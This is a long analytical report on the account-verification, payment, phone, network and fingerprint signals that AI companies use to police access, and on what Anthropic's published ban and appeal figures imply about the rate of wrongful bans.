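Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, mainly to stop criminals from moving money, and the results are not very encouraging. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the whole anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. These estimates depend on uncertain guesses about the total amount of criminal money. They also count money recovered, so they miss any crimes that people gave up on because they couldn't get a bank account. Still, anyone who claims that deterrence is the main benefit should be able to show evidence of it, though deterrence is hard to measure.

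The results are poor partly because many firms don't carry out the checks properly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to company-formation firms in over 180 countries. International standards require such firms to identify their clients. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identification at all. A criminal needs only one lax firm, and could likewise misuse AI through a single provider that had a comparable model and did not check. This gives proponents a reason to want a common rule, and sceptics a reason to doubt that voluntary checks achieve much.

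Banks have also dropped whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. A bank may face an enormous fine for serving a money launderer, but it loses only a small account when it turns away an honest charity. If the charity works in a war zone, closing its account is often cheaper than investigating it. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that low profit was the main cause, and that the customers most affected were small money-transfer firms, non-profit organisations working in risky places, and foreign banks that sent little business. In 2013, Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families depended on for money from relatives abroad.

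AI companies face similar incentives. A user who pays $20 a month brings in less each month than an hour of a skilled reviewer's time costs, so a company that considers only its own costs will rarely investigate a doubtful case carefully. Losing access to an AI model is usually less serious than losing a bank account, because there are other models. But banks are looking for something fairly well defined, the movement of illegal money, while an AI company can tell very little from a name and a passport about what somebody will ask a model.

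### People who cannot or will not finish

Some people have no document to show. In 2023 the World Bank's Identification for Development programme estimated that about 850 million people had no official identification, mostly in poorer countries in Africa and South Asia. This figure overstates how many people AI companies turn away, since many of the 850 million are children and many have no internet access. But it also omits people who count as having identification and can still fail the check because their passport has expired, their card has no photo, or their only valid document is a temporary paper one. OpenAI's acceptance of residence permits should help migrants who don't want to send a passport or don't have a current one.

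Others lack the equipment. Pew Research Center surveys in 2024 found that about nine in ten American adults owned a smartphone, but only about eight in ten of those aged 65 or over. Anthropic used to accept "a phone or a computer with a camera" and now requires a phone, which excludes some people who could have finished the earlier check. They could borrow a phone, but they would have to photograph their passport with someone else's device. The check can also fail for people who have a good phone. One developer's check froze on a Mac and then timed out on a recent iPhone.

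A third group could pass the check but refuses to take it. In the *OpenAI Non-Announcement* thread, developers objected to sending their faces and documents to a company they had not chosen, and one worried about what would happen to the data if that company went bankrupt or was hacked. A journalist hiding from a government, or a woman hiding from a violent former partner, has a more serious reason to avoid another record linking a legal name to an account. If a company counts everyone who drops out as a stopped abuser, it will overestimate the benefit of the check and miss much of the harm.

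A solo developer in the same thread said that the check and the risk of a sudden ban had persuaded them to prepare alternatives to OpenAI, even though this would take time and energy. For a business, that is probably a sensible precaution whether or not it passes the check.

### Error rates by skin tone, age and sex

Among people who do finish the check, the software may reject some groups more often than others. The most relevant test is *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 3,991 people try five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document, and counted how often each product rejected a genuine person.

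Two of the five products treated all groups about equally, but one of them still turned away roughly one genuine person in ten (a false negative rate of 10.5%, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points). Another product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others, and one had better results for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants.

A much larger study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), tested only the face-matching step. It ran 189 algorithms on 18 million images of more than 8 million people for the US standards agency NIST. It measured false negatives, in which the software fails to recognise the right person, separately from false positives. For most algorithms, false negative rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than three. With lower-quality border photos, false negatives were higher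 for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, particularly older people. Selfies taken quickly in poor light may be closer in quality to those photos than to studio portraits.

False positives, in which the software accepts the wrong person, varied far more, often by a factor of 10 to 100 between regions of birth. They were generally highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Rates were typically two to five times as high for women as for men, and were also higher for the elderly and for children. A false positive makes it easier for a stranger or relative to pass with a stolen document. This doesn't lock anyone out at the time, but if the service allows only one account per person, the document's owner may later find that their identity has already been used.

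None of these numbers can be attributed to Persona. Fatima and colleagues did not name the products, and face-matching software has improved considerably since 2019. Persona's customers can also choose their own settings, so two AI companies could get different error rates from the same vendor. The studies do show that differences can be large enough to matter and that buyers have to test for them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a failure rate, either overall or for any group.

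The number of retries greatly affects the final harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million legitimate users take a check that wrongly rejects 10% of them. With one attempt, 100,000 people fail. If every failure were due to chance, a second attempt would cut that to 10,000. But if half of the 100,000 have a lasting problem, such as an old photo or a name in another alphabet, that half will fail again with the same document, leaving about 55,000 people rejected after two attempts. To help people with lasting problems, the company has to accept a different document or have a person review the case. Anthropic's published procedure offers both options, while OpenAI's doesn't routinely offer either.

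### What can happen to the stored documents

People who pass the check also take on a risk, because somebody now holds a copy of their passport and an image of their face. If these leak, the harm can last longer than the week or so of nuisance from a leaked card number, because a passport costs money to replace and a face can't be replaced.

Such leaks have already happened. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that an attack on an outside customer-service provider might have exposed photos of government documents belonging to about 70,000 users. Many of these users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. This is an uncomfortable parallel with Anthropic's June statement, because the users most exposed were those trying to correct a possible mistake. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy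 customers' data, including images of identity documents. The breach affected about 69,000 people. Encryption would not have prevented it, since the workers had permission to see the records.

Specialist verification firms have had security incidents too. The news site 404 Media reported in June 2024 that login details for an administrator at AU10TIX, which checked identities for companies including TikTok, Uber and X, had been available online for more than a year and gave access to people's documents. The Next Web reports that roughly 2,500 files belonging to another firm, Persona, were accessible on a US government-authorised system, though their sensitivity is unclear and nothing in the report indicates that they were users' passports. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but dropped it after users objected, partly because it is backed by the investor Peter Thiel's firm,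 which has also invested in Anthropic.

Anthropic has publicly promised not to train models on identity data or share it for marketing, and to collect only the minimum it needs. It makes an exception for valid legal demands, as any company would have to, and that exception matters to people who are more worried about governments than hackers.

Anthropic's promises about its vendors became a little looser over the summer. On the earlier help page, which was still up in June, Anthropic named Persona as the only outside party and promised that Persona would delete data in line with Anthropic's retention limits and the law. The later page refers to "fraud prevention partners" and no longer includes the promise about deletion. Anthropic still says that it decides how long to keep the data and refers users to its privacy policy, so the change doesn't prove that anyone now keeps passports for longer.

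Illinois treats facial geometry as biometric data and, according to The Next Web, sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting it without proper consent. Facebook settled a case under that law for $650 million in 2021. The law gives some companies a financial reason to obtain consent, but a company that has obtained it can still lose the data.

The surest way to protect identity data is to hold less of it. OpenAI's description of its age checks shows that a company can learn the answer to one question without receiving the document, and some digital credentials could also hide the person's identity from the company that relies on them. Age is an easy case, however. To stop a banned person from coming back, somebody has to keep enough information to recognise them, and that information can leak.

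## Payment, phone and network signals

Companies also judge accounts by the payment card, the phone number that receives a verification code, and the network and device used for each connection. Unlike a request to photograph a passport, these checks often become visible to users only when one fails. AI companies publish some of their rules about cards and phone numbers, but most measurements of how such signals perform come from payment processors, social media and ordinary websites.

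### What a card shows

The first digits of a card number identify the issuing bank, its country and usually whether the card is credit, debit or prepaid. The customer adds a billing address, and the company can see their IP address and device. If these all point to the same country, the company has some evidence of where the customer is. Unless the card is prepaid, the company can also assume that a bank once checked the customer's identity.

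According to OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?*, a card must come from a bank in a region the company supports. In *Why was my card declined?*, Anthropic asks customers to check that their billing address matches the card's country of origin and the address their bank has on file. Honest customers can fail these tests because they moved and forgot to tell their bank, or because they are studying abroad and kept their card from home. Anthropic itself mentions firms that need a different business location on their bills for VAT.

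A customer whose card is declined can try another one, as OpenAI recommends, so a decline is a fairly mild outcome. But each new attempt may make the customer look more suspicious. *Payment fraud red flags*, a guide from the large payment processor Stripe, lists three different cards from one customer in a short period as a warning sign, particularly if some attempts fail.

Stripe's guide also warns about prepaid and virtual cards, which people can buy anonymously and throw away. OpenAI doesn't accept prepaid cards for API credits. Google AI Studio, where developers get access to Google's models, rejects them too, according to a Latin American developer's *Feature Request*. The developer says prepaid cards from financial technology firms are the normal way to pay for online services in the region, and many self-taught programmers have no other way to pay. Anthropic has listed prepaid cards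 among its accepted payment methods, so accepting them can also be a workable policy.

The developer suggested that Google place a temporary hold on some of the card's balance. A hold would show that the card has money on it, but not who is using it, so it would help a company worried about unpaid bills much more than one trying to keep banned customers out.

### Risk scores from payment processors

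Stripe combines many signals into a risk score for each payment. Michael Manapat, a Stripe employee, said on Product Hunt that there were thousands of these signals and gave three examples: how many payments Stripe had seen on the card, the distance between the network address and the billing address, and whether the same device had paid with other cards. He was replying to someone who had tested some suspect cards, found nothing wrong with them, and received many complaints from customers.

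A business can decide what to do with the score. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Stripe allows payments with an "elevated" risk by default, and on some plans the business can review them by hand. Businesses can also write their own rules, such as blocking every payment above $1,000 when the network address and the card come from different countries (The Next Web, 2018). Such a rule would stop some thieves, but also any honest customer who makes a purchase that large while on holiday abroad.

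When Stripe catches a stolen card at one business, it flags the network address and device involved for the other businesses that use Stripe. This makes it harder for a thief to move on to another shop, but anyone who shares the thief's address or device may be treated as suspicious by a company they have never dealt with. Stripe says suspected fraud fell by 71% over five months at businesses using Affirm, Cash App, Klarna and PayPal. That figure doesn't measure how many legitimate payments Stripe blocked.

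OpenAI and Anthropic both accept Link, Stripe's digital wallet, so Stripe presumably handles some of their payments. Neither company publishes the scores at which it refuses a payment, or says whether a bad score can lead to a ban.

Stripe's payment scores are designed to predict fraudulent payments, but an AI company may want to predict other kinds of abuse. Someone can plan a cyberattack while paying honestly with their own card. A suspicious card is a good reason to refuse the payment but weak evidence that the customer wants to write malware.

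### Bans within seconds of paying

Some Claude users say that Anthropic banned them almost immediately after they paid. *Claude Is Banning Paid Accounts Within Seconds of Signup* describes people who created an account, paid, and received the invoice and the ban email in the same minute. *'Account Suspended' Right After Payment?* (gipyeong-lee, 2026) covered the same complaints in mid-May. Anthropic had not commented on these user reports, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the cause.

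If a new account is banned before its owner has typed a message, the ban can't depend on what they asked the model. It must come from an account-level signal or a fault. A payment gives the company several new facts, including the card number, the billing address and perhaps a processor's risk score, so it would be a natural moment to score the account again.

AnthropicWHAT's *Users report Claude account suspensions after payment, with charges still applied* summarises a discussion in which one user said that some credit cards led to automatic bans, and that a second account with the same details but a different card had worked. This suggests that the card triggered the ban. It is about as close to an experiment as the reports get, but it involves only one customer, and other things may have changed between the two attempts. Opening a second account with another card is also what a banned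 abuser would do.

The other explanations, which are guesses, include VPNs, device fingerprints, network addresses with a bad history, and a mismatch between the billing address and the user's location. gipyeong-lee also lists switching between browser tabs during payment, but there is no real evidence for this.

Some people who paid but couldn't get access had not been banned. Anthropic acknowledged in *New Subscription Activation & Payment Issues* (2026) that a fault beginning on 8 January had charged new subscribers without giving them what they had bought. It promised them refunds or access. The fault does not explain why a user would receive an email about a breach of the terms.

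OpenAI customers have made similar complaints, usually about bans that came hours or days after a payment. *$200 Pro Account Banned 6 Hours After Purchase* (2026) describes the loss of an account on 9 June after light use. In *Regarding the account being banned after a successful renewal*, cryusxin reports that automatic renewal failed and that the ban came four hours after a manual renewal.

In *Switching subscription plans can lead to account bans* (2026), about half a dozen users said they had changed plans and then lost their accounts, mostly on 25 or 26 June. A thread with that title attracts people who switched plans, so these reports are weaker evidence than they seem that switching caused the bans. To show that it did, one would need to know how many other customers switched in June and kept their accounts. One banned user in the thread hadn't switched that month.

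The most detailed post in the thread, if accurate, suggests that OpenAI's system may have misread a routine cancellation as an attempt to get money back. The user upgraded through Google Play on 12 June for $116.04 and arranged a downgrade on 23 June. Three days later, Google Play sent an "Order Cancellation Receipt" and OpenAI closed the account. According to the user, OpenAI's support staff then wrote that the user might have filed a payment dispute, and asked the user to withdraw it and change the plan in the account settings. The user said there was no dispute, and that they couldn't open the settings because OpenAI had locked them out. OpenAI upheld the ban without explaining it, and later closed the thread because staff can't discuss individual cases in public.

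Faults can also cause wrongful suspensions on a larger scale. OpenAI acknowledged in an incident notice that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, and said it had restored them.

### Who has no suitable card

The World Bank's Global Findex is the main survey of how people save and pay. The 2025 edition is based on interviews with about 145,000 adults in 141 economies. According to Microfinance Gateway's *Global Findex Database*, 79% of adults worldwide have a financial account and 1.3 billion do not. The Better Than Cash Alliance, which campaigns for digital payments, says about half of the adults without accounts live in Bangladesh, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan.

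None of these figures measures how many people have a card that works for foreign purchases, and an account is often not enough. The Alliance reports that only 42% of adults in low- and middle-income countries paid a merchant digitally. *Data from the Global Findex 2025*, from the World Bank, reports that only 20% of adults in Arab countries outside Africa use their account with a card or phone. Evertry, which sells virtual cards and so has an interest in the problem, says that banks in Nigeria, Ghana and Egypt may have switched off customers' foreign spending or set their monthly foreign currency allowance to zero. The number of adults without a suitable card is therefore probably well above 1.3 billion, although many of them don't want to buy AI services.

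Companies can avoid this by accepting local payment systems. OpenAI's *Multi‑currency billing* lists UPI in India, Pix in Brazil, GoPay in Indonesia and several Korean options for ChatGPT subscriptions. UPI covers only the Go and Plus plans, not the more expensive Pro and Business plans. OpenAI sells API credits only in US dollars. An Indian student with no international card can therefore pay for ChatGPT but may have no way to pay to build software with OpenAI's models.

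### Phone numbers and the price of a fake one

In a phone check, the company sends a code to a number and the user types it in. This shows little more than that the user can receive messages at that number. Companies use phone checks mainly because numbers cost money, which makes it more expensive to open accounts in bulk.

Anthropic requires every new Claude user to verify a phone number with a code and accepts only mobile numbers from supported locations, according to its page *Verify your phone number*. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, people can generally use ChatGPT without a phone check, but developers need one for their first API key, and users sometimes need one to open Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Both companies refuse landlines and internet-based (VoIP) numbers, which OpenAI says are often associated with more fraud, and both let one number verify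 at most three accounts.

The best evidence on what a phone check costs an abuser comes from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks websites that sell fake phone verifications. A seller keeps thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, receives the verification code on one of them and passes it to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, analysed the index's data from July 2024 to July 2025.

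The researchers identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. They use four at a time for the price index and keep others in reserve. Each day, a program collects the price and stock for each combination of country and platform. The index weights the average price by stock, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. It covers 197 countries, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), and more than 500 platforms. Most of the platforms are social networks, shops, games and other general services, but OpenAI is among them.

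Average prices per verification ranged widely between countries, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*:

| Country of the phone number | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also depend on the platform. The average worldwide price of a verification was $0.08 for Facebook, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that stricter vetting might explain the higher prices for messaging apps.

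Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but prices on sites such as Facebook showed no link to elections. Telegram and WhatsApp show a user's number to other people, so somebody who wants to look local has to buy a local number. A fake Facebook account can use a number from any country. AI accounts are more like Facebook accounts because nobody else sees the number, so a buyer can pick the cheapest country that the company accepts.

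When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies the business service behind them, so platforms have learned to block these numbers. A physical SIM from an ordinary carrier is harder to single out because it looks much like any other customer's.

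A buyer using the seller with a 21% success rate would need nearly five attempts on average to get a working account. Even if the seller charged the average US price for failed attempts too, each working account would still cost only about $1.24.

Phone checks can probably stop a lot of cheap abuse, but not a well-funded group. Verifying 20,000 accounts, roughly the size of the proxy network that Anthropic found, would cost about $5,200 at the US average price and $98,600 at the Japanese average. If each account also had a $20 monthly subscription, the group would be spending $400,000 a month, so an extra $5,200 would hardly matter. But someone who wanted thousands of free accounts worth five cents each would lose money even on a 26-cent check. The researchers also suspect that state-backed groups mostly use their own infrastructure, in which case market prices are a poor guide to their costs.

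### People without the right number

An evader can buy a British number for ten cents, but legitimate users are limited to the number they already have. About 86% of adults worldwide own a mobile phone, according to BusinessDay's *Mobile-phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies*. Many of the rest would not use an AI model anyway, but some people use the internet on a shared phone or a library computer. If a family of five shares one phone, the limit of three accounts per number shuts out two of them.

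People who own a phone can run into the same limit. In *Codex sign-in asks for phone verification on paid account*, a paying ChatGPT customer could not open Codex because OpenAI's system rejected their number as already linked to the maximum number of accounts. They had no record of using it that often and couldn't see which accounts were linked to it. One possible explanation is that phone companies reissue old numbers, so a previous owner may have used up the allowance. Another customer in the thread reported the same problem from Vietnam.

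In *Unable to use API, phone number reached max uses*, an employee couldn't get an API key for work, although their employer had paid, because their personal number had already verified three accounts. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* suggests trying another number or returning to an old account. OpenAI frees a number 30 days after a consumer permanently deletes a ChatGPT account, with some exceptions. Anthropic's support staff can unlink a number from an old account if the user can still log in to that account.

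Codes can also arrive late or not at all. Google warns that codes for its own phone checks can be delayed in densely populated areas and where a carrier maintains its equipment badly. OpenAI offers WhatsApp as an alternative to text messages in 12 countries, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

Somebody without a suitable number could buy a verification from the sellers that spammers use, probably for less than the price of a cup of coffee. Their account would share a number, or at least a supplier, with fraudulent accounts, and a system that looks for links between accounts might later ban them. So the check may turn a legitimate user away, or push them into behaviour that makes them look like an abuser.

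Making fake numbers more expensive can also burden honest people. Photo ID rules for SIM cards seem to raise costs for sellers of fake numbers, but they move the identity check to the phone shop, where people without documents fail it. In April 2025, Britain passed a more targeted law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that these sellers use. If the law works, it should do little harm to honest customers, because they don't need hundreds of SIM cards.

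### One address, many people

Every device on the internet sends its traffic from a numerical address, called an IP address. Websites use this address to estimate a visitor's location and recognise repeat visits. If an attack comes from an address, a site's operators may block it on the assumption that a single person, household or office uses it.

That assumption is wrong for a growing share of the internet. IPv4, the older address system, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and registries gave the largest blocks to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago. By the early 2010s, the registries had run out of unallocated addresses. Many internet providers now use carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT), in which hundreds or thousands of customers share one public address, as the phones and laptops in one house do through a home router. Customers don't choose this and usually don't know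 about it.

How much this matters can be worked out from one assumption. Suppose each user has a probability of 0.001 of being abusive, independently of the others. The probability that an address with *n* users contains at least one abuser is

*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

This is 0.1% with one user and about 39% with 500. The last column below shows what would happen to a million users if a company detected abusers perfectly and blocked each abuser's whole address.

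| Users per address | Chance that the address contains an abuser | Legitimate users blocked, per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | about 9,000 |
| 50 | 4.9% | about 47,800 |
| 500 | 39% | about 392,600 |
| 2,000 | 86% | about 863,800 |

Only the number of people who share an address changes from row to row. Each person is equally likely to be an abuser in every row, and the company catches the same 1,000 abusers. Real abusers may cluster on certain addresses, in which case fewer addresses would contain one and the harm would be smaller.

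Most users of AI companies' services log in, so the companies can judge each account separately instead of blocking whole addresses. The number of people sharing an address still matters when a company uses the address to link accounts. If three people share an address and one is an abuser, the other two may well know that person, but if 500 strangers share it through CGNAT, the link is almost no evidence of a connection. This matters most for new users, who have no history on the service to weigh against a bad address.

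### What Cloudflare found

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up other firms' websites, published the most detailed study of this problem in October 2025. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed set out to find IP addresses that many people share and see how websites treat them.

The researchers first needed known examples of CGNAT. They ran traceroute, a tool that lists the machines a message passes through, on more than 9,000 measurement devices around the world. If a message passes through addresses reserved for shared use on its way from the home router to the public internet, the provider is probably using CGNAT. They also searched public records for addresses whose names contained terms such as "cgnat", and checked whether those providers used it. For comparison, they collected the addresses of VPNs and proxies, partly by subscribing to the services.

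*An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a set of slides by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, describes a dataset of 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 addresses without large-scale sharing. The researchers trained a model to tell the three types apart using a 1% sample of web requests. The best clue was the variety of requests, because 500 people sharing an address use different browsers and visit unrelated sites, while an automated program on one machine may send a huge number of very similar requests. Neighbouring addresses also helped, because providers tend to use whole blocks for CGNAT while VPN addresses are more scattered.

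The model was 98% accurate on addresses held back for testing and 96% accurate on separate data from a proxy service and a mobile provider. Most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses misclassified as CGNAT.

The researchers next compared how much of the traffic from each address looked automated. The median was almost the same, at 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for the others. The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7% against 13.1%, because some unshared addresses sent only automated traffic. Even so, websites rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as the others.

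The limits came from rules that Cloudflare's customers had set for their websites, not from Cloudflare's own bot detector, which gave the two groups similar scores. CGNAT addresses sent 16 times as many requests as unshared ones, which probably explains much of the difference. If a site allows 100 requests a minute from each address, 500 people sharing an address will exceed the limit by loading one page each, while a program that sends 90 requests will not. The comparison counts addresses rather than people, and a limit on one shared address can affect hundreds of users.

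Brazil, India and the United States had the most CGNAT addresses, but countries in much of Africa and in Central and South-East Asia had the highest proportion of them. More people also seemed to share each African address. A website that treats every address the same will therefore tend to restrict users in these regions more often.

The study covers websites in general and doesn't measure what AI companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic may already adjust for shared addresses, but neither publishes figures that would show whether it does.

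### VPNs and location

A VPN sends a user's traffic through another computer, so websites receive that computer's address instead of the user's. Abusers use VPNs to hide, but people also use them on hotel Wi-Fi, and many employers require them. Stripe's *Identity risk scoring* recommends looking at the combination of signals, because a VPN user with a clean history is different from one with a three-minute-old email address and typing that looks automated.

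Sites can often detect a VPN from public lists of VPN addresses or from timing. According to The Next Web, Stripe's software measures how long messages take to travel to the user and back. If the visible address is nearby but replies are slow, the user may be somewhere else. A slow home connection can also cause delays, so timing works better when combined with other signals.

*Best VPN for Claude in 2026* (Nikolic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's rules don't mention VPNs by name and depend on where the user physically is, so a user in Germany may connect through a French server. Nikolic tried Claude with five VPNs and had no trouble on servers in his own country. On a German server, three worked normally and two led to a one-click check. The results suggest that Anthropic doesn't automatically block every VPN address, but this was a small test for a shopping guide and can't show what happens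 to an account after months of VPN use.

It is harder to tell permitted VPN users from people in unsupported countries. A user in Berlin and a user in Moscow who connect through the same American server have the same network address, so the company needs other clues, such as the card, the phone number or the time zone set on the device. According to Nikolic, Anthropic began suspending accounts it saw connecting through VPNs from unsupported places in October 2026. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports that Anthropic's letters to users in Russia cited suspicious signals.

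In *None-US Claude users*, Amir6, a user outside the US, describes getting a similar message in June that linked "suspicious signals" to the supported-country policy. Anthropic refunded his membership and credits. He guessed that the cause was his brief use of Claude Fable, which the US government had just closed to foreigners. The timing is consistent with his explanation, but the cause could also have been an error in inferring his location from his network address.

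### Browser and device fingerprints

A device fingerprint is a profile that a website builds from details of the user's browser and machine, such as the software version, screen size, fonts and time zone. The combination may be rare even though each detail is common, so a company can use it to recognise someone who has deleted their cookies, changed networks and opened a new account.

Fingerprints identify people less reliably than their name suggests. In *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018), Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry examined about two million fingerprints from visitors to a large French website and found that only 33.6% were unique. Among phone fingerprints, only 18.5% were unique, partly because millions of people own the same model with the same settings. Methods have changed since then, but identical machines are still hard to tell apart. If a school sets up 300 identical laptops in the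 same way, its students may look like one person with 300 accounts.

The opposite error is to mistake one person for several. A browser update changes the fingerprint, and some privacy browsers alter it on purpose. A user who also travels or uses a VPN may then look like a stranger who has the password. Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the machine, so people who share a computer at home or in an internet café can be linked to each other's record.

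Users can rarely tell whether one of these signals led to their ban. After ChatGPT customers reported a wave of deactivations from 7 November 2026, one suspected that logging in through VPN servers in different countries was the cause, but *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) reports no confirmation. Such guesses can be wrong. In a Google case, the developer who posted *Appeal Regarding False Positive ToS Flag on Developer Account* first blamed frequent changes of network address and a proxy, but later mentioned removing OpenClaw, an outside AI agent tool that broke Google's rules. Google's staff linked the recent bans to such tools, not to anyone's network, and said the company was automatically restoring all the affected accounts.

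## Automated bans and what the published figures show about errors

Every six months Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned, appeals it has received and bans it has lifted on appeal. These counts are the best evidence of how many bans are mistaken, because they also cover bans that nobody complained about in public. The next best evidence is a company's admission of a mistake. This confirms that legitimate users lost access, but the company usually doesn't say how many. Forum complaints are the weakest evidence, because the writer may have broken a rule without knowing or admitting it, but they are often the only record of what happened to people after a company declared a problem fixed.

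### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic launched its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The counts in the table come from Anthropic's first release (2025) and its updates of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from these counts, which Anthropic rounds.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
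|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year and overturned about 25 times as many bans. It banned about 63,000 accounts a day on average, so human reviewers can hardly have checked more than a fraction of them beforehand.

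Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. With its first two sets of figures, it named only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. In January 2026 it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rule on supported regions. It may have begun to count more kinds of ban then, so the first two rows may not be comparable with the last two. But Anthropic listed the same grounds in July, so the new wording doesn't explain the rise from 1.45 million to 11.4 million.

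Growth in the number of users, stricter enforcement and a surge in mass-produced accounts could all explain the increase. The proxy network described in Anthropic's report on distillation ran about 20,000 accounts at once. It would take about 500 networks of that size to account for the increase, though a network that keeps replacing the accounts it loses could use far more than 20,000 in six months.

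Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by reason. The only kind of harm it counts on the same page is child sexual abuse. It made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Even if every report concerned a different account and Anthropic banned all of them, those accounts would make up about 0.13% of the bans.

### How many of the bans were wrong

If Anthropic was right to lift 42,000 bans, at least 0.37% of its bans in the latest period were mistakes. This minimum may be slightly too high, because some of the 42,000 may be bans from late 2025 that Anthropic reviewed in 2026. A company may also lift a ban out of leniency, as Google did in early 2026 for people who had broken its rules.

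The appeal figures barely limit how high the share of wrongful bans could be. Anthropic did not reverse the bans in the other 356,000 appeals. If it decided all of those appeals, and did so correctly, about 3.1% of all bans would be confirmed as right. The users behind the remaining 96.5% did not appeal, so nobody has confirmed whether those bans were right. The counts alone are therefore compatible with any share of wrongful bans from 0.37% to about 97%.

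The top of that range is implausible, and assuming that reviewers decide every appeal correctly narrows it a lot. Under that assumption, the 42,000 successful appellants are all the wrongly banned users who appealed. If *q* is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, the total number of wrongful bans is *42,000 / q*.

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal (*q*) | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
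|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.74% |
| 20% | 210,000 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5% | about 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The last row applies the overturn rate to all 11.4 million bans. This assumes that wrongly banned users are no more likely to appeal than other banned users, which is probably false. Someone who has lost two years of work has more reason to appeal than someone who runs thousands of throwaway accounts and can open another more quickly. So 1.2 million is probably too high, if reviewers are accurate.

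However, many wrongly banned users will not appeal. Someone who tried the free version twice may not bother, and someone who can't follow an English email may not know how. If the share who appealed, *q*, was between a tenth and a half, Anthropic would have wrongly banned between 84,000 and 420,000 accounts in six months. The range for *q* is a guess, and nobody has measured it for an AI company.

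Wrongly rejected appeals push the estimate up. If reviewers wrongly reject one appeal for every one they rightly accept, every number of wrongful bans in the table doubles, though the last row doubles only if *q* also stays at 3.5%. Appeals still waiting for a decision also raise the estimate. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still waiting at the end of June, Anthropic had lifted 14% of the bans it had reconsidered. The 398,000 may also include more than one appeal from the same person.

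The change in the share of bans overturned is perhaps more informative than its level. It rose from 0.12% to 0.37% in half a year, while the number of bans rose eightfold. If the same kinds of people appealed and reviewers kept the same standards, the share of bans that were wrong roughly tripled. But reviewers may have become more generous, or Anthropic may have made appealing easier for people with a good case. The share of bans that led to an appeal hardly changed, which is weak evidence against a big change in who appeals.

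### The numbers that would settle it

Neither 0.37% nor 10.6% is a false positive rate. Calculating one requires the number of legitimate accounts, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If there were 100 million (an invented figure), 42,000 wrongful bans would mean a rate of about 0.04%, and 1.2 million would mean 1.2%. Anthropic has published one related fact under EU law, which is that its average monthly users in the EU were "well below" 45 million in the six months to October 2025. That is an upper limit for one region before the jump in bans, so it is not much use as a denominator.

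Anthropic could estimate the share of bans that are wrong by auditing a random sample, as Facebook did with its detector. If it audited 1,000 bans and found that 10% were wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Anthropic receives 1,000 appeals in half a day. It would also need to split the results by the reason for each ban.

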